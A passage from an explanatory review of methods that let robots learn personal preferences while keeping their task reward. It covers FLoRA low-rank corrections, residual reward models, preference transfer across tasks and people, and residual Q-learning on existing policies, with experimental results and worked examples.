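A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the robot begins with its old reward. As the answers come in, training adjusts A and B to reduce the usual cross-entropy loss, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the corrected reward.

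### How well does FLoRA keep the task?

Marta and colleagues tested FLoRA on six simulated tasks. In three of them, an arm had to stay on the right side while closing a drawer, pressing a button, or pressing a button behind a wall. These tasks used 200 or 400 comparisons. In the other three, which used 20 to 100 comparisons, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot had to move forward while holding their body or head high. A program made the comparisons and got about 10% of them wrong.

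The researchers compared FLoRA with fine-tuning the whole network, co-training on the old and new comparisons, and an earlier method, SURF. SURF creates extra training examples by cropping clips and by having the reward model label pairs when its confidence is high. The table shows the total reward for pressing the button, first for the task and then for the style. Higher is better, and a style score of 0 means the arm never strayed to the left.

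| Method | Task, 200 comparisons | Style, 200 comparisons | Task, 400 comparisons | Style, 400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 1,044 | −13 | 1,825 | −4.4 |
| SURF | 738 | −21 | 1,941 | −13.4 |
| Co-training | 1,035 | −4.9 | 1,638 | −11.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 210 | −22 | 1,290 | −7.4 |

Each of the six tasks was tested with two budgets. FLoRA had the highest task score, or tied for it, in nine of the 12 tests, and fine-tuning had the lowest in 11. FLoRA had the best style score in only two. Its advantage is therefore that the robot doesn't forget the task, and there is little evidence that FLoRA learns the new preference better. The results are averages of five runs that varied widely, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

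A style score can also be misleading by itself, because an arm that waits on the right and never touches the button gets a perfect score. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark of 312 simulated manipulation tasks, therefore measures whether a robot completes the task separately from whether it satisfies the preference.

FLoRA also works together with other methods. Combining it with SURF gave a higher task score than either method alone in all 12 tests.

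These tests may underestimate how much a reward model would forget in a home. The program that answered the questions judged clips by the task reward plus the style reward, so its answers still contained some information about the task. An owner who thinks only about her laptop would give less information about the task.

### Two tests on real robots

For the tests on real robots, the researchers trained policies in simulation and transferred them without further training. A program again answered the questions, but the researchers report that it made no difference when they answered instead.

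In one test, a Franka arm had to close a drawer slowly after 200 preference comparisons. Over six attempts per method, FLoRA pushed the drawer farther in than SURF or fine-tuning, and at the lowest average speed, 1.8 centimetres per second. None of the methods closed the drawer completely, because the spring in the real drawer behaved differently from the simulated one.

In the other test, a four-legged Spot robot had to follow a person while staying on a particular side of them, after learning from 100 comparisons. The table shows the results of 20 attempts per method. An attempt succeeded if the robot came within half a metre of its goal, and a near-collision means Spot's built-in collision avoidance took over.

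| | FLoRA | SURF | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Near-collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average final distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF succeeded slightly more often than FLoRA, but it nearly walked into the person in eight of the 20 attempts, compared with two for FLoRA. Fine-tuning had a very low success rate, but its average distance was almost the same as FLoRA's. The fine-tuned robot probably often stopped just outside the half-metre limit, so it had forgotten less of the task than its success rate suggests.

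### What does a low-rank correction assume?

At rank 1, the correction to a layer computes one weighted sum of the layer's inputs and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that sum, to its outputs. FLoRA therefore assumes that a new preference requires only a few such changes to a network already trained on the task. This is plausible for "keep away from the laptop", since the network only has to detect one situation and lower the reward there.

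Marta and colleagues base the low-rank assumption on two observations. Earlier research found that language models need only a small number of adjustable parameters for fine-tuning, and in the drawer task the preferences concerned only a small part of the possible states. But the second observation doesn't directly imply a low rank, because a preference about a small region may need a complicated correction, and a rank-1 correction can change the reward in every state.

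A low rank also limits how many ways a layer can change, but not the size of the change. In the linear reward from the cup example, any change to the weights has rank 1, so the restriction would have no effect. Freezing W preserves the original weights, but the robot acts on the corrected output, so the correction can still override what the model learned about the task. In the drawer task, the distance between the adapted rewards and the original one was 0.216 for FLoRA and 0.327 for fine-tuning, so FLoRA reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it.

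The assumption should fail when the new preference requires the network to work very differently. A robot that has to water plants instead of carrying coffee needs a new reward rather than a correction to the old one. Marta and colleagues acknowledge that even a high rank may not be enough for large changes, and that the best rank may depend on the task. In their cheetah test, ranks from 2 to 32 worked about equally well. The strength of the correction, α, mattered more, because raising it improved the style but worsened performance on the task.

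*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* applies low-rank adaptation to many people's reward functions at once and assumes that those functions share some structure, whereas FLoRA assumes only that one person's preference is a small change to one reward function.

### Keeping the old reward and adding a residual

A robot can also leave its old reward completely outside the network that it trains. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) add the two together:

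r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

Here s is the state and a is the action. The *prior reward*, r₀, is available before the person answers any questions and never changes. The *residual*, r′, is a neural network that learns a correction from comparisons. It takes the prior's value as an extra input, so the correction can depend on what the prior already rewards.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the sum of the prior and the residual, so the residual only has to learn what the prior doesn't explain. If the prior rewards delivery and short routes, the residual can learn the laptop penalty while the reward of 5 for delivery stays fixed.

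Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of prior:

- A *proxy reward* is a simple formula that a person writes, such as the negative distance between the robot's hand and the object.
- A *language reward* is code that the language model GPT-5 writes from a description of the task. The researchers keep the best of five versions.
- An *imitation reward* comes from demonstrations, 50 of them in the tests where the robot knew the objects' positions.

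The residual's output always lies between −1 and 1. Without this limit, the residual could overrule the prior. But the limit also prevents the residual from correcting some of the prior's errors. If the prior gave 3 for every moment above the laptop, the residual could lower this only to 2, and the robot would not stay away however many questions the person answered. The researchers therefore scale down any prior whose values vary too much. The limit can also be useful. If the prior gave a penalty of −5 for hitting someone, the penalty would stay at −4 or below whatever the person answered about the laptop.

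The reward model can still forget the task, however. If the prior gives only 0.1 per step for progress towards the goal, a residual of −1 outweighs it.

### What residual rewards achieved

The researchers compared residual rewards with PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from comparisons, on eight simulated tasks. Residual rewards led to better results with all three kinds of prior. In two of the tasks, robots trained on the prior alone succeeded in at most 60% of attempts, while those trained with the complete method reached 100%. The method was also less affected by wrong answers. When 10% of the answers about pressing a button were wrong, the robot succeeded 98.8% of the time with a proxy reward and 16% with an existing method that had no prior.

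Fine-tuning did badly here too, but for the opposite reason. The network barely changed because switching from one loss to another had reduced the training signal to almost zero. When the researchers fine-tuned an imitation reward on comparisons, the robot's success at pressing the button stalled at 20%. With the same reward as a frozen prior, it reached 100%.

Five volunteers then gave 400 answers about a simulated arm that opened a window. The residual method learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide for difficult pairs, so the volunteers did not rely entirely on their own judgement.

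The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to a real Franka arm. After 800,000 training steps, the residual method succeeded in 95% of attempts at pushing a block to a goal, compared with 90% for PEBBLE. In a harder task, picking up the block and carrying it to a goal, the residual method succeeded in 95% of attempts and PEBBLE in none. The prior in both tasks rewarded only moving the hand closer to the block.

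In nearly all of these experiments, a program answered the comparisons according to the task's true reward, and the residual learned what the prior had left out of the task. The results show that comparisons can complete a rough reward, but they are only indirect evidence that a robot could learn a personal preference this way and still do the task.

### When the prior is wrong

A wrong prior doesn't always stop the robot from learning a task. When the researchers reversed the proxy reward for pressing a button, so that it penalised the arm for getting closer, the robot still learned to succeed every time. The residual receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that low values are good. But in a task where the arm had to unlock a door, the robot learned more slowly with the reversed prior than with PEBBLE, which uses no prior.

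A prior can also be subtly wrong. For the two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote a reward that added points for speed, an upright posture and height. A walker could earn half the maximum by standing still, whereas the true reward multiplied posture by speed and gave much less for standing. The residual first had to cancel this incentive, and the robot learned more slowly than with a simple penalty for leaning over.

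The program also has to be able to calculate the prior at every step. Adding a residual when the old reward is unknown requires a different method.

### Learning the task and the preference separately

Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, separate what a task requires from how a particular person wants it done, much as Narcomey and colleagues do with hard and soft constraints. To shake hands, a robot has to move its hand to the other person's, but how firmly it should grip depends on the person. They train the policy on

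r = λr_task + r_learned

where r_task is a simple formula from the designer and r_learned comes from comparisons. The weight λ falls steadily to zero by the end of training, because the rough formula might otherwise distort the final behaviour.

This resembles a residual reward, but the comparisons train r_learned alone instead of the sum. r_learned therefore has to account for all of the person's answers, including any that depend on the task, and by the end of training it is the only reward left. If the owner's answers concerned only the laptop, r_learned might contain only a penalty for exposure. The robot would deliver the coffee while λ was high, but as λ approached zero, standing still would become the best option. Gradually removing the task reward would then cause the forgetting that FLoRA is meant to prevent.

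Liu and Chen's experiment avoids this problem. A simulated robot had to bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth without spilling it, moving too fast or pressing too hard. The task formula was the negative distance between the spoon and the mouth. A program answered the questions based on the whole result, including whether the person got the food, so the learned reward could also cover the task. The robot did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, and much better than one trained with comparisons alone.

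But it needed 50,000 comparisons of complete feeding attempts. Even at three to five seconds per comparison, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to answer them all. The starting value of λ also needed careful tuning, and the results come from only three runs.

Researchers still combine a task reward with a learned one. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the learned reward on people's comparisons and their reasons for them, and adds the task reward when training the policy.

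### Can the preference be removed again?

The owner may later buy a waterproof laptop and want the robot to take the short route again. How easily the robot can undo the preference depends on what each method keeps unchanged.

| Method | What stays frozen | What the comparisons train | Reward after removing the learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | The original network | Two small matrices per hidden layer | Exactly the original reward |
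| Residual rewards | The prior reward | A network with outputs from −1 to 1 | The prior, which may be too rough for the task |
| Task decoupling | The task formula, while its weight falls to zero | A complete second reward | The task formula, if the robot restores its weight |

Of the three methods, FLoRA separates the preference from task knowledge most cleanly, because its original reward was already good enough for the task. In the other two, the learned part may contain both the person's preference and knowledge the robot needs for the task, so removing the preference would also remove that knowledge. None of the three papers tests removing a preference after training.

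If the robot uses a trained policy, restoring the old reward doesn't immediately restore the old behaviour. The policy has to learn the short route again, unless the robot kept a copy of the old policy. The review *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that preferences are easy to reverse and inspect when a robot stores them outside the policy's weights.

Restoring a saved copy of the original network would undo ordinary fine-tuning as completely as removing FLoRA's correction undoes its change. Separate corrections are more useful when someone has taught the robot several preferences and wants to withdraw only one, since the robot could drop the correction for the laptop and keep the one for personal space. But corrections that work well separately may interfere with each other in the same network, and Marta and colleagues leave combining them to future work. They warn that combining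 corrections is riskier for robots than for models that generate text or images, because a robot that stops following its original task may behave unsafely.

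## Can preferences carry over to new tasks and new people without starting again?

A robot that has learned to steer clear of its owner's laptop when carrying coffee may next have to help her assemble a shelf, or carry coffee for her new flatmate. Some of her preferences may still apply to assembling the shelf, even though the task is different. When it carries coffee for the flatmate, the robot has already learned which features of the task can matter, but not how much each one matters to him. Few-shot adaptation makes learning a new task faster, but it still requires answers to questions about that task. Other methods try to do without those answers, or to learn a new person's preferences from very few.

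### Using the same weights in a longer task

The simplest way to carry a preference over to a new task is to describe both tasks with the same features and keep the weights. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) tried this with people assembling a model aeroplane, which took 17 steps and about nine minutes. A robot could help by fetching each part before the person asks for it, but it would have to predict their next step. The researchers learned each person's preferences from a six-step task with bolts, wires and spacers, which took less than four minutes, so that the robot wouldn't need to watch them build the aeroplane first.

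The features describe actions in terms that fit both tasks. Two of them record whether an action uses the same part or the same tool as the previous one. The other four measure physical and mental effort, each in an early and a late version:

early effort = (1 − ψ) × effort

late effort = ψ × effort

where ψ is the fraction of the task that the person has completed. Suppose that she rates the physical effort of screwing in a long bolt as 6. If she does this nine-tenths of the way through, it adds 5.4 to late effort and 0.6 to early effort. Someone who likes to leave the hard work until the end therefore has a high weight on late effort. Because ψ is a fraction and not a count of steps, it means the same in a short task and a long one.

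The robot learns the weights from the order of a person's actions in the short task and uses them to predict her actions in the aeroplane task. It learns them by matching feature totals, as FERL does with demonstrations. For 19 graduate students, it predicted 86.6% of the actions correctly, compared with 54.3% when choosing at random among the possible actions and 82.8% when using random weights on the same features. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over guessing therefore came from having suitable features, and the rest came from learning each person's weights. The personal weights helped more at the beginning, when the robot predicted the first action correctly for 11 of the 19 people, compared with one in three by chance.

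The robot had some information about the new task, because participants tried each action once and rated its effort. One participant liked to leave physically hard work until the end, but the last few actions in the short task also happened to need more concentration. The robot learned a preference for leaving both physical and mental effort until the end, so it predicted the wrong first step for the aeroplane. Another participant put off attaching the propeller hub, probably for fear of breaking the propellers. The robot didn't predict this because the short task had no feature for that concern.

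In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) have a real robot correct such mistakes while the person works. After a wrong prediction, the robot learns new weights from the person's actions so far combined with its earlier prediction for the rest of the task. If the person takes an action more than three steps earlier or later than predicted, the robot shows a list of further features and asks whether any of them matter.

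With 18 people, this robot predicted 81.8% of actions when it started from the short task's weights and 79.2% when it started from random ones. The transferred weights gave 76.9% without any updates. Participants waited significantly less than with a robot that moved only on request, but they didn't finish the aeroplane significantly faster. Adding features made a larger difference to accuracy. In a follow-up with ten people, the researchers removed the feature for keeping the same part, which many participants used. The robot predicted 84% of actions when it could ask about missing features and 71% when it could only change weights.

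Someone still has to design the short task. The robot can learn whether a person prefers saving time or saving money only if the task makes her choose between them. *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences* (Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to select a task automatically. One favours tasks in which different weights lead to as many different behaviours as possible, so that the robot can learn the weights accurately. The other favours tasks after which any remaining uncertainty about the weights wouldn't change the prediction in the new task.

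The cup example shows why the robot may not need accurate weights. The person prefers route B whenever exposure counts more than three-sevenths (about 0.43) as much as length. If a short task shows only that exposure counts at least half as much, the robot can't tell whether its relative weight is 0.5 or 5, but it will choose route B either way. In studies with 22 people online and 19 in person, source tasks that scored well on either criterion led to better predictions, and tasks selected for matching behaviour could sometimes be shorter.

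Stefanos Nikolaidis, a co-author of all three papers, expects similar results for cooking, moving furniture and house repairs, according to USC Viterbi's *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds* (2023). The user studies so far have all involved assembly. They also tested whether the robot could predict what a person would do herself, which is not always what she would want a robot to do.

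### Copying answers from one task to another

Effort ratings and lists of features aren't available for every task. *PEARL* (2023) instead copies people's answers about an earlier task onto behaviours in a new one. To decide which behaviours correspond, it uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. A window-closing movement and a drawer-closing movement may have no positions in common, so the cost compares distances within each task:

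cost = Σ (d(i, i′) − d(j, j′))² T(i, j) T(i′, j′)

Here i and i′ are trajectories from the old task, j and j′ are trajectories from the new one, d is the distance between two trajectories in the same task, and T(i, j) is how strongly the method matches i with j.

Suppose the old task has trajectories A, B and C, with distances of 1 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 4 between A and C. In the new task, P and Q are 3 apart, Q and R are 1 apart, and P and R are 4 apart. Matching A with R, B with Q and C with P preserves all three distances. If a person preferred A to C, the robot predicts she would prefer R to P.

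Distances alone don't always determine the correct match. If the three trajectories in each task were evenly spaced along a line, the mirror-image match would also fit the distances perfectly, but it would reverse that label. Copied labels are therefore noisy. To account for this uncertainty, *PEARL* trains a reward model that represents each reward as a distribution instead of a single number.

### PrefO2O: matching preferences in a learned space

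Wang and colleagues point out that *PEARL* compares raw states and actions, which makes the match unreliable when the tasks differ a lot, and requires both tasks to describe them with the same number of values. Their own method, PrefO2O, first learns a space in which preferences from different tasks look alike. It trains three networks together on answers about earlier tasks:

- A *trajectory encoder* turns each clip into a short list of numbers. Each task has its own input layer, so the robots can have different numbers of joints, but the later layers are shared.
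- A *preference autoencoder* takes the difference between two encoded clips and compresses it. Training encourages the result to predict which clip the person preferred, and to have a similar average and spread in every task.
- A *reward model* calculates a reward from the encoded clip.

On a new task, the robot starts with the trained encoder and reward model, and both continue to learn. The autoencoder stays frozen as a reference. As the robot acts, the program pairs up the new clips and uses optimal transport to match each pair with pairs that people judged in the earlier tasks. The labels of the matched pairs, weighted by the strength of each match, determine the new pair's label. If 70% of the matching weight comes from pairs in which people preferred the first clip, the new pair gets the same label with a confidence of 0.7.

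The program multiplies this confidence by exp(−e/ē), where e is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the new pair and ē is its average error on the old ones. With a confidence of 0.7 and an average error, the label's influence on training is 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26. With twice the average error, the influence falls to 0.09. The robot also learns mostly from familiar pairs at first and includes more unfamiliar ones later.

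Wang and colleagues tested PrefO2O on five simulated Meta-World tasks, such as opening a door and closing a window, on stacking and pick-and-place tasks from another simulator, and on a two-legged walker. PrefO2O used 100 answers per source task, as few as few-shot adaptation used in the same experiments, and none about the target task. At three to five seconds each, the answers for three source tasks take 15 to 25 minutes. Robots trained with PrefO2O did better than those trained with *PEARL* or with labels from GPT-4o, which judged images of the clips. They matched and sometimes beat robots that learned from the true reward, which is possible because those robots started from scratch. When the source tasks came from a different robot arm, performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

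The researchers also transferred the policies from simulation to a real robot arm. PrefO2O stacked one cube on another in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for *PEARL*, and completed the pick-and-place task in six of ten, compared with one. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but the differences are large.

Removing the learned space hurt performance most consistently, which supports the argument against matching raw movements. Without the pre-trained reward model, the robot learned more slowly at the start but often caught up. A single source task sometimes worked almost as well as several, depending on which task it was.

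The preferences that PrefO2O transfers seem to be mostly about doing a task well. In the learned space, clips that people preferred tended to show more progress towards the object and, to a lesser extent, straighter paths and smoother movement. A robot that has learned to favour direct paths could easily send the coffee over the laptop, because route A is a straight line and route B is about 30% longer than one. The people who answered were graduate students and staff, and the researchers measured success at the task, so the experiments don't show whether one person's unusual preference would carry over.

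### Does "stay far away" mean the same thing in every task?

All these methods assume that a preference keeps its meaning. The assembly work requires the same features and similar weights in both tasks. *PEARL* requires that behaviours in corresponding places deserve the same label. Wang and colleagues' method requires tasks from a related family, such as manipulation, and they acknowledge that it can't yet handle preferences about anything absent from the source tasks. A familiar feature whose meaning has changed is a harder problem, because the robot may not notice the change.

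Suppose a robot has one feature for how close its hand is to whatever is nearby, and learned a weight of −2 for it while working around a hot stove. It now has to hand someone a cup, and can hold it out 30 or 70 centimetres from her. Being within easy reach is worth 0.5 to her, and the closer position raises closeness by 0.4. With a weight of −1, the closer position would score 0.1 higher than the farther one. With the weight of −2 from the stove, it scores 0.3 lower, so the robot stays back and she has to lean over. A hard constraint that the cup must reach her hand would prevent the worst of this, but the robot might still approach with its arm awkwardly stretched out.

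Her preference may not have changed. If she wanted distance from the stove because of the heat, the right feature was the risk of burning something, which is close to zero in a handover. Calibrated features make this kind of adjustment. Physical effort also transferred well between the assembly tasks, partly because people rated it again for the new actions, which kept the feature's meaning the same while its values changed. Distance in centimetres is a worse candidate for transfer, though it looks more objective, because the same distance can be safe, rude or useless.

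Sometimes the preference changes, for example because the person is tired. Nemlekar and colleagues simulated 20 people whose weights were roughly reversed in the new task, so that 0.8 became 0.2. A robot that kept the old weights predicted 62% of their actions, and one that updated them predicted 69%. The updating robot did about as well starting from the old weights as from random ones, so a wrong starting point did no measurable harm. When the preferences stayed the same, the robot predicted 73% of actions with the old weights and 69% with random ones. This is a good reason to transfer weights as a first guess, at least when mistakes do little harm. In the assembly studies, the robot could at worst reach for the wrong part, but a robot that wrongly assumes it may come close to someone with a knife could hurt them before it updates.

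PrefO2O has no comparable safeguard. Its confidence falls when a pair of clips looks unfamiliar or when the matched pairs have conflicting labels, but moving towards a person's hand could look just like moving towards a drawer handle. PrefO2O would then label the pair with high confidence, possibly wrongly, and no human answer would correct the label. It would be safer to ask the person a few questions about the new task, starting with features whose meaning depends on the object, such as distance.

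### Shared features and personal weights

When the task stays the same and the person changes, the robot can keep the features and learn new weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn these features from many people's answers. The reward for person h is

r(x) = w_h · φ(x)

where x is a behaviour, φ is a neural network that everyone shares, and w_h is the person's own list of weights. Training on the whole group adjusts both. For a new person, φ stays frozen, and the robot only has to find the weights that best explain her answers under the Bradley–Terry formula, a simple problem that a few examples can solve. This is the linear reward that the cup-carrying robot started with, except that nobody has to name the features. The two base rewards that Cai and colleagues adapted to new users have the same form.

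A single shared reward can match people's choices less often than separate rewards for groups with different preferences. Suppose half of the population has weights of (−1, −1) on length and laptop exposure, and half has (−1, 0). The first group chooses route B with probability 0.60 and the second with probability 0.43, so a robot that takes route B for everyone matches people's choices 51.5% of the time. If the robot knows which group the person asking belongs to, it can take route A for the second group and match their choices (0.60 + 0.57) / 2 = 58.5% of the time overall.

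Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a model's error on the training data can be from its error on the whole population. With m people who each give n answers, the part of the bound that matters most depends on

(V_within / n + V_between) / m

where V_within is how much the error varies between one person's answers, and V_between is how much the average error varies between people. If both are 0.1, then 1,000 answers give 0.0101 with 10 people, 0.0011 with 100 people and 0.0002 with 1,000 people. More answers from the same ten people can never bring it below 0.01. In practice, the network also needs several answers from some of the same people, because a single answer can't show which preferences go together.

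The method has so far been tested on language models, not robots. Its benefit grew with the number of people and with how much they disagreed. When people mostly agree, one shared reward is better in theory because it needs fewer examples. The method can serve a newcomer whose preferences differ from everyone else's, but only if a new combination of the learned features can express those preferences. If nobody in the original group cared about laptops, φ probably doesn't measure laptop exposure, and changing the weights can't add it.

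### Inferring a hidden variable from a person's answers

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the list of weights with a hidden variable, z, that stands for what makes one person's preferences different from another's. An encoder network reads a person's answers and returns a probability distribution over z, and a reward network takes both the state and z. Training minimises

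loss = −average log P(answers | z) + KL(distribution from the encoder, prior)

The first term fits the reward to the person's answers. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard starting distribution. Penalizing this distance makes the encoder less likely to infer detailed preferences from only a few answers.

This resembles the belief about the weights that a robot can update with Bayes' rule after each comparison, but the encoder learns to produce the belief directly. The reward can also depend on z in complicated ways. For example, one value of z could represent people who worry about the laptop only when the cup is full, whereas with personal weights, φ would need a separate feature for this. However, z is harder to read or edit than a weight, and the encoder may be inaccurate for people unlike those in its training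 data.

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested VPL on simulated robots but had to adapt it. Their users labelled single clips as good or bad instead of comparing two, and the researchers simplified the encoder and the starting distribution. VPL's results there are therefore only indirect evidence about the original method.

### A few rewards for many people

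Kim and colleagues' own method, PREC, doesn't give each person a separate reward. A company that sells walking aids or powered exoskeletons has to check every policy before anyone uses it, and can't do this for thousands of individual ones. PREC therefore learns a small number of representative rewards, which the company chooses in advance, and trains one policy for each:

1. An encoder learns from everyone's recorded movements to predict how the robot's state will change. It uses no human labels, so mistakes in the labels can't affect it, and it then stays frozen.
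2. The program creates the chosen number of reward networks on top of the encoder and assigns each person to the one that best explains her labels.
3. Each reward network trains on the labels of its own group. Everyone else's labels also count, but only at 5% of the weight, which keeps a very small group from overfitting.
4. The program repeats the assignment and the training eight times, then trains the policies.

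If the first group's reward network gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to a person's three labels, their product is 0.50. If the second group's network gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the product is 0.12. The person is assigned to the first group because its product is higher, provided that both groups were equally likely beforehand.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users. Each user gave different weights to three features, such as posture, energy use and the regularity of the gait, and labelled 50 or 100 clips. In some tests, the researchers changed 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes. They measured users' average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality.

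Without label noise, three or five representative rewards did better on all three measures than one reward for everyone, a separate reward for each user, or the adapted VPL, probably because 50 labels are too few to learn one person's reward, while a group of six users has 300. The result mostly held with noise. On the one-legged hopper, representative rewards had a clear advantage with 10 to 50 labels per user, but with 500, separate rewards gave the highest average and geometric mean.

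All 30 users were programs whose preferences fitted three known features, and no physical robot was involved. The users who benefited had also supplied the labels that trained the rewards. A newcomer could label a few clips, join the group whose reward best fits her labels, and get a finished policy without further training. But if she is the only person in her building who minds coffee near a laptop, the closest group's policy may still move it over the keyboard. A robot could start with the group's reward and add a personal correction as she answers more questions. This would fit the finding that separate rewards do better once there are enough labels. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and each personal correction would give the company another policy to check.

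## Why do these methods need a reward the robot can change, and what works without one?

A person who buys a robot may receive only its finished policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements. If the manufacturer trained the network to imitate demonstrations, there is no weight on laptop exposure to adjust and no reward model to fine-tune. Most of the methods described so far can't help her, for a reason that rests on three premises:

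1. The methods store a preference in the reward.
2. A changed reward affects the robot's behaviour only when a planner or a training process optimises it again.
3. Many current policies imitate demonstrations and come with neither a reward nor a process for optimising one.

The main methods all work by changing the reward, although they change different parts of it, so they don't apply directly to policies without a reward the robot can change.

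| Method | What it changes | What it needs access to |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from corrections | The weights | The features and a planner |
| Feature traces | The list of features, then the weights | The positions of the arm and objects, and a planner |
| FLEX | The list of features, then the weights | The features' code, demonstrations and a planner |
| Few-shot adaptation | The reward network's parameters | A pre-trained reward network and reinforcement learning |
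| FLoRA | Small matrices added to the reward network | The original reward network and reinforcement learning |
| Residual Reward Models | An added reward term | The old reward's value at every step and reinforcement learning |

The second premise holds because a reward only ranks trajectories. After a push changes the weights, the robot still carries the cup along route A until a planner searches again or a policy has been trained on the new reward.

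Some robot policies are trained without a reward. Vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movements, are usually made by attaching an action-producing part to a pre-trained model of images and language and training it on demonstrations, as Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*. Even a policy that did learn from a reward may come without it. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had access only to the policy network of GT Sophy, a racing policy that had beaten the best human players of the game Gran Turismo Sport.

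An engineer could still collect comparisons, learn a reward from scratch and train the policy on it, but comparisons about the laptop alone would again teach the robot nothing about delivering the coffee. The engineer also needs a record of the old policy's objective, and under certain assumptions the policy's action probabilities provide one.

### What a policy's probabilities reveal about its reward

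Residual Q-learning adds a new reward to an old one that nobody knows. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, build on this method, which some of the same researchers had introduced earlier. It assumes that the old policy is a *maximum-entropy policy*, which earns as much reward as it can while keeping its actions fairly random. Such a policy chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / α)

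where Q(s, a) is the long-term value of taking that action, and α sets how random the policy is. This is the noisily rational model again, with 1/α in place of β, but it now describes the robot's choices instead of a person's. Taking logarithms gives

α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the same for every action in that state. The probabilities therefore show how far one action is ahead of another, even if nobody knows the reward behind them.

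Suppose a policy makes a single choice, taking route A with probability 0.9 and route B with probability 0.1. If α is 1, the old reward for A must be log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 higher than for B. The owner now adds a penalty of 5 per unit of laptop exposure. To get the new probabilities, the robot multiplies each old one by exp(added reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| | Old probability | Added reward | Product | New probability |
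|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, exposure 0.8 | 0.9 | −4.0 | 0.016 | 0.21 |
| Route B, exposure 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.061 | 0.79 |

This fails if the old policy never takes route B, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. It also works poorly if the probability is very small. If B's probability had started at 0.001, the same penalty would raise it to only 0.03, and making the two routes equally likely would require a penalty of about 10 per unit.

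That is a serious limitation for policies that imitate demonstrations. The demonstrators may never have gone around a laptop because there was none on the table. The policy then gives the detour a tiny probability, and residual Q-learning treats that low probability as a strong reason against the detour.

The result also depends on α, which the policy's owner may not know. If the true value were 2, the old reward for route A would be 4.4 higher than for route B, instead of 2.2. With the same penalty and the new policy's own α still at 1, route B would then have a probability of only 0.29. In practice, researchers tune how much weight the old policy gets relative to the new reward.

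A real movement consists of many actions, and an early one can lead the arm towards the laptop or away from it. The robot therefore learns a residual value, Q_R, which is the long-term difference that the added reward makes. When the old and new policies have the same α, the update is

Q_R(s, a) ← r_new(s, a) + γ × average of α log Σ π(a′ | s′) exp(Q_R(s′, a′) / α)

Here s′ is the next state, the average is over possible next states, the sum is over the next actions a′, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The old reward affects the update only through π, which gives more weight to the actions that the old policy favoured.

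Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, present the same idea as ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

r = r_new + ω′ log π(a | s)

where ω′ is the number to tune. The policy thus supplies a substitute for its own missing reward. They also show that this explains a common practice in fine-tuning, which is to penalise the new policy for moving away from the old one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Researchers usually regard the penalty as a way to limit change. If the old policy is a maximum-entropy policy with the right α, however, the penalty is equivalent to optimising the sum of the old and new rewards. The paper acknowledges that real policies may be neither maximum-entropy nor optimal.

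### Learning the added reward from interventions

In the example, the owner knew she wanted a penalty of 5. MEReQ instead learns the added reward by having a person watch the robot and take control when she dislikes what it does. The added reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights start at zero. MEReQ learns the weights by matching feature totals, as FERL does with demonstrations, and runs the current policy in a simulator for comparison. Residual Q-learning then updates the policy. This repeats until she intervenes less often than a chosen limit.

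The program also learns from the periods when she doesn't intervene. It treats the first part of each period as good enough and leaves out the last part because it made her take over.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that should stay in the right-hand lane and a simulated arm that should push a wine bottle near its base. A program gave the corrections. On average, MEReQ needed fewer corrections than methods that copied them or learned the complete reward. In the bottle task, its average reward was −140.5, compared with −157.5 for the next best method and −115.9 for the correcting program.

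One of the competing methods started from the old policy but learned the complete reward without using the old policy's probabilities. In the bottle task, it lost this advantage after the first round and needed interventions as often as a robot that started with a random policy. This suggests that the method has to keep using the old policy's probabilities as it learns.

In tests with a person, MEReQ again needed fewer interventions than the methods that learned the complete reward, both on the simulated highway and with a real arm. However, each method had only three trials. MEReQ also requires someone to choose the features and a simulator for every policy update.

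### Adding a reward without retraining

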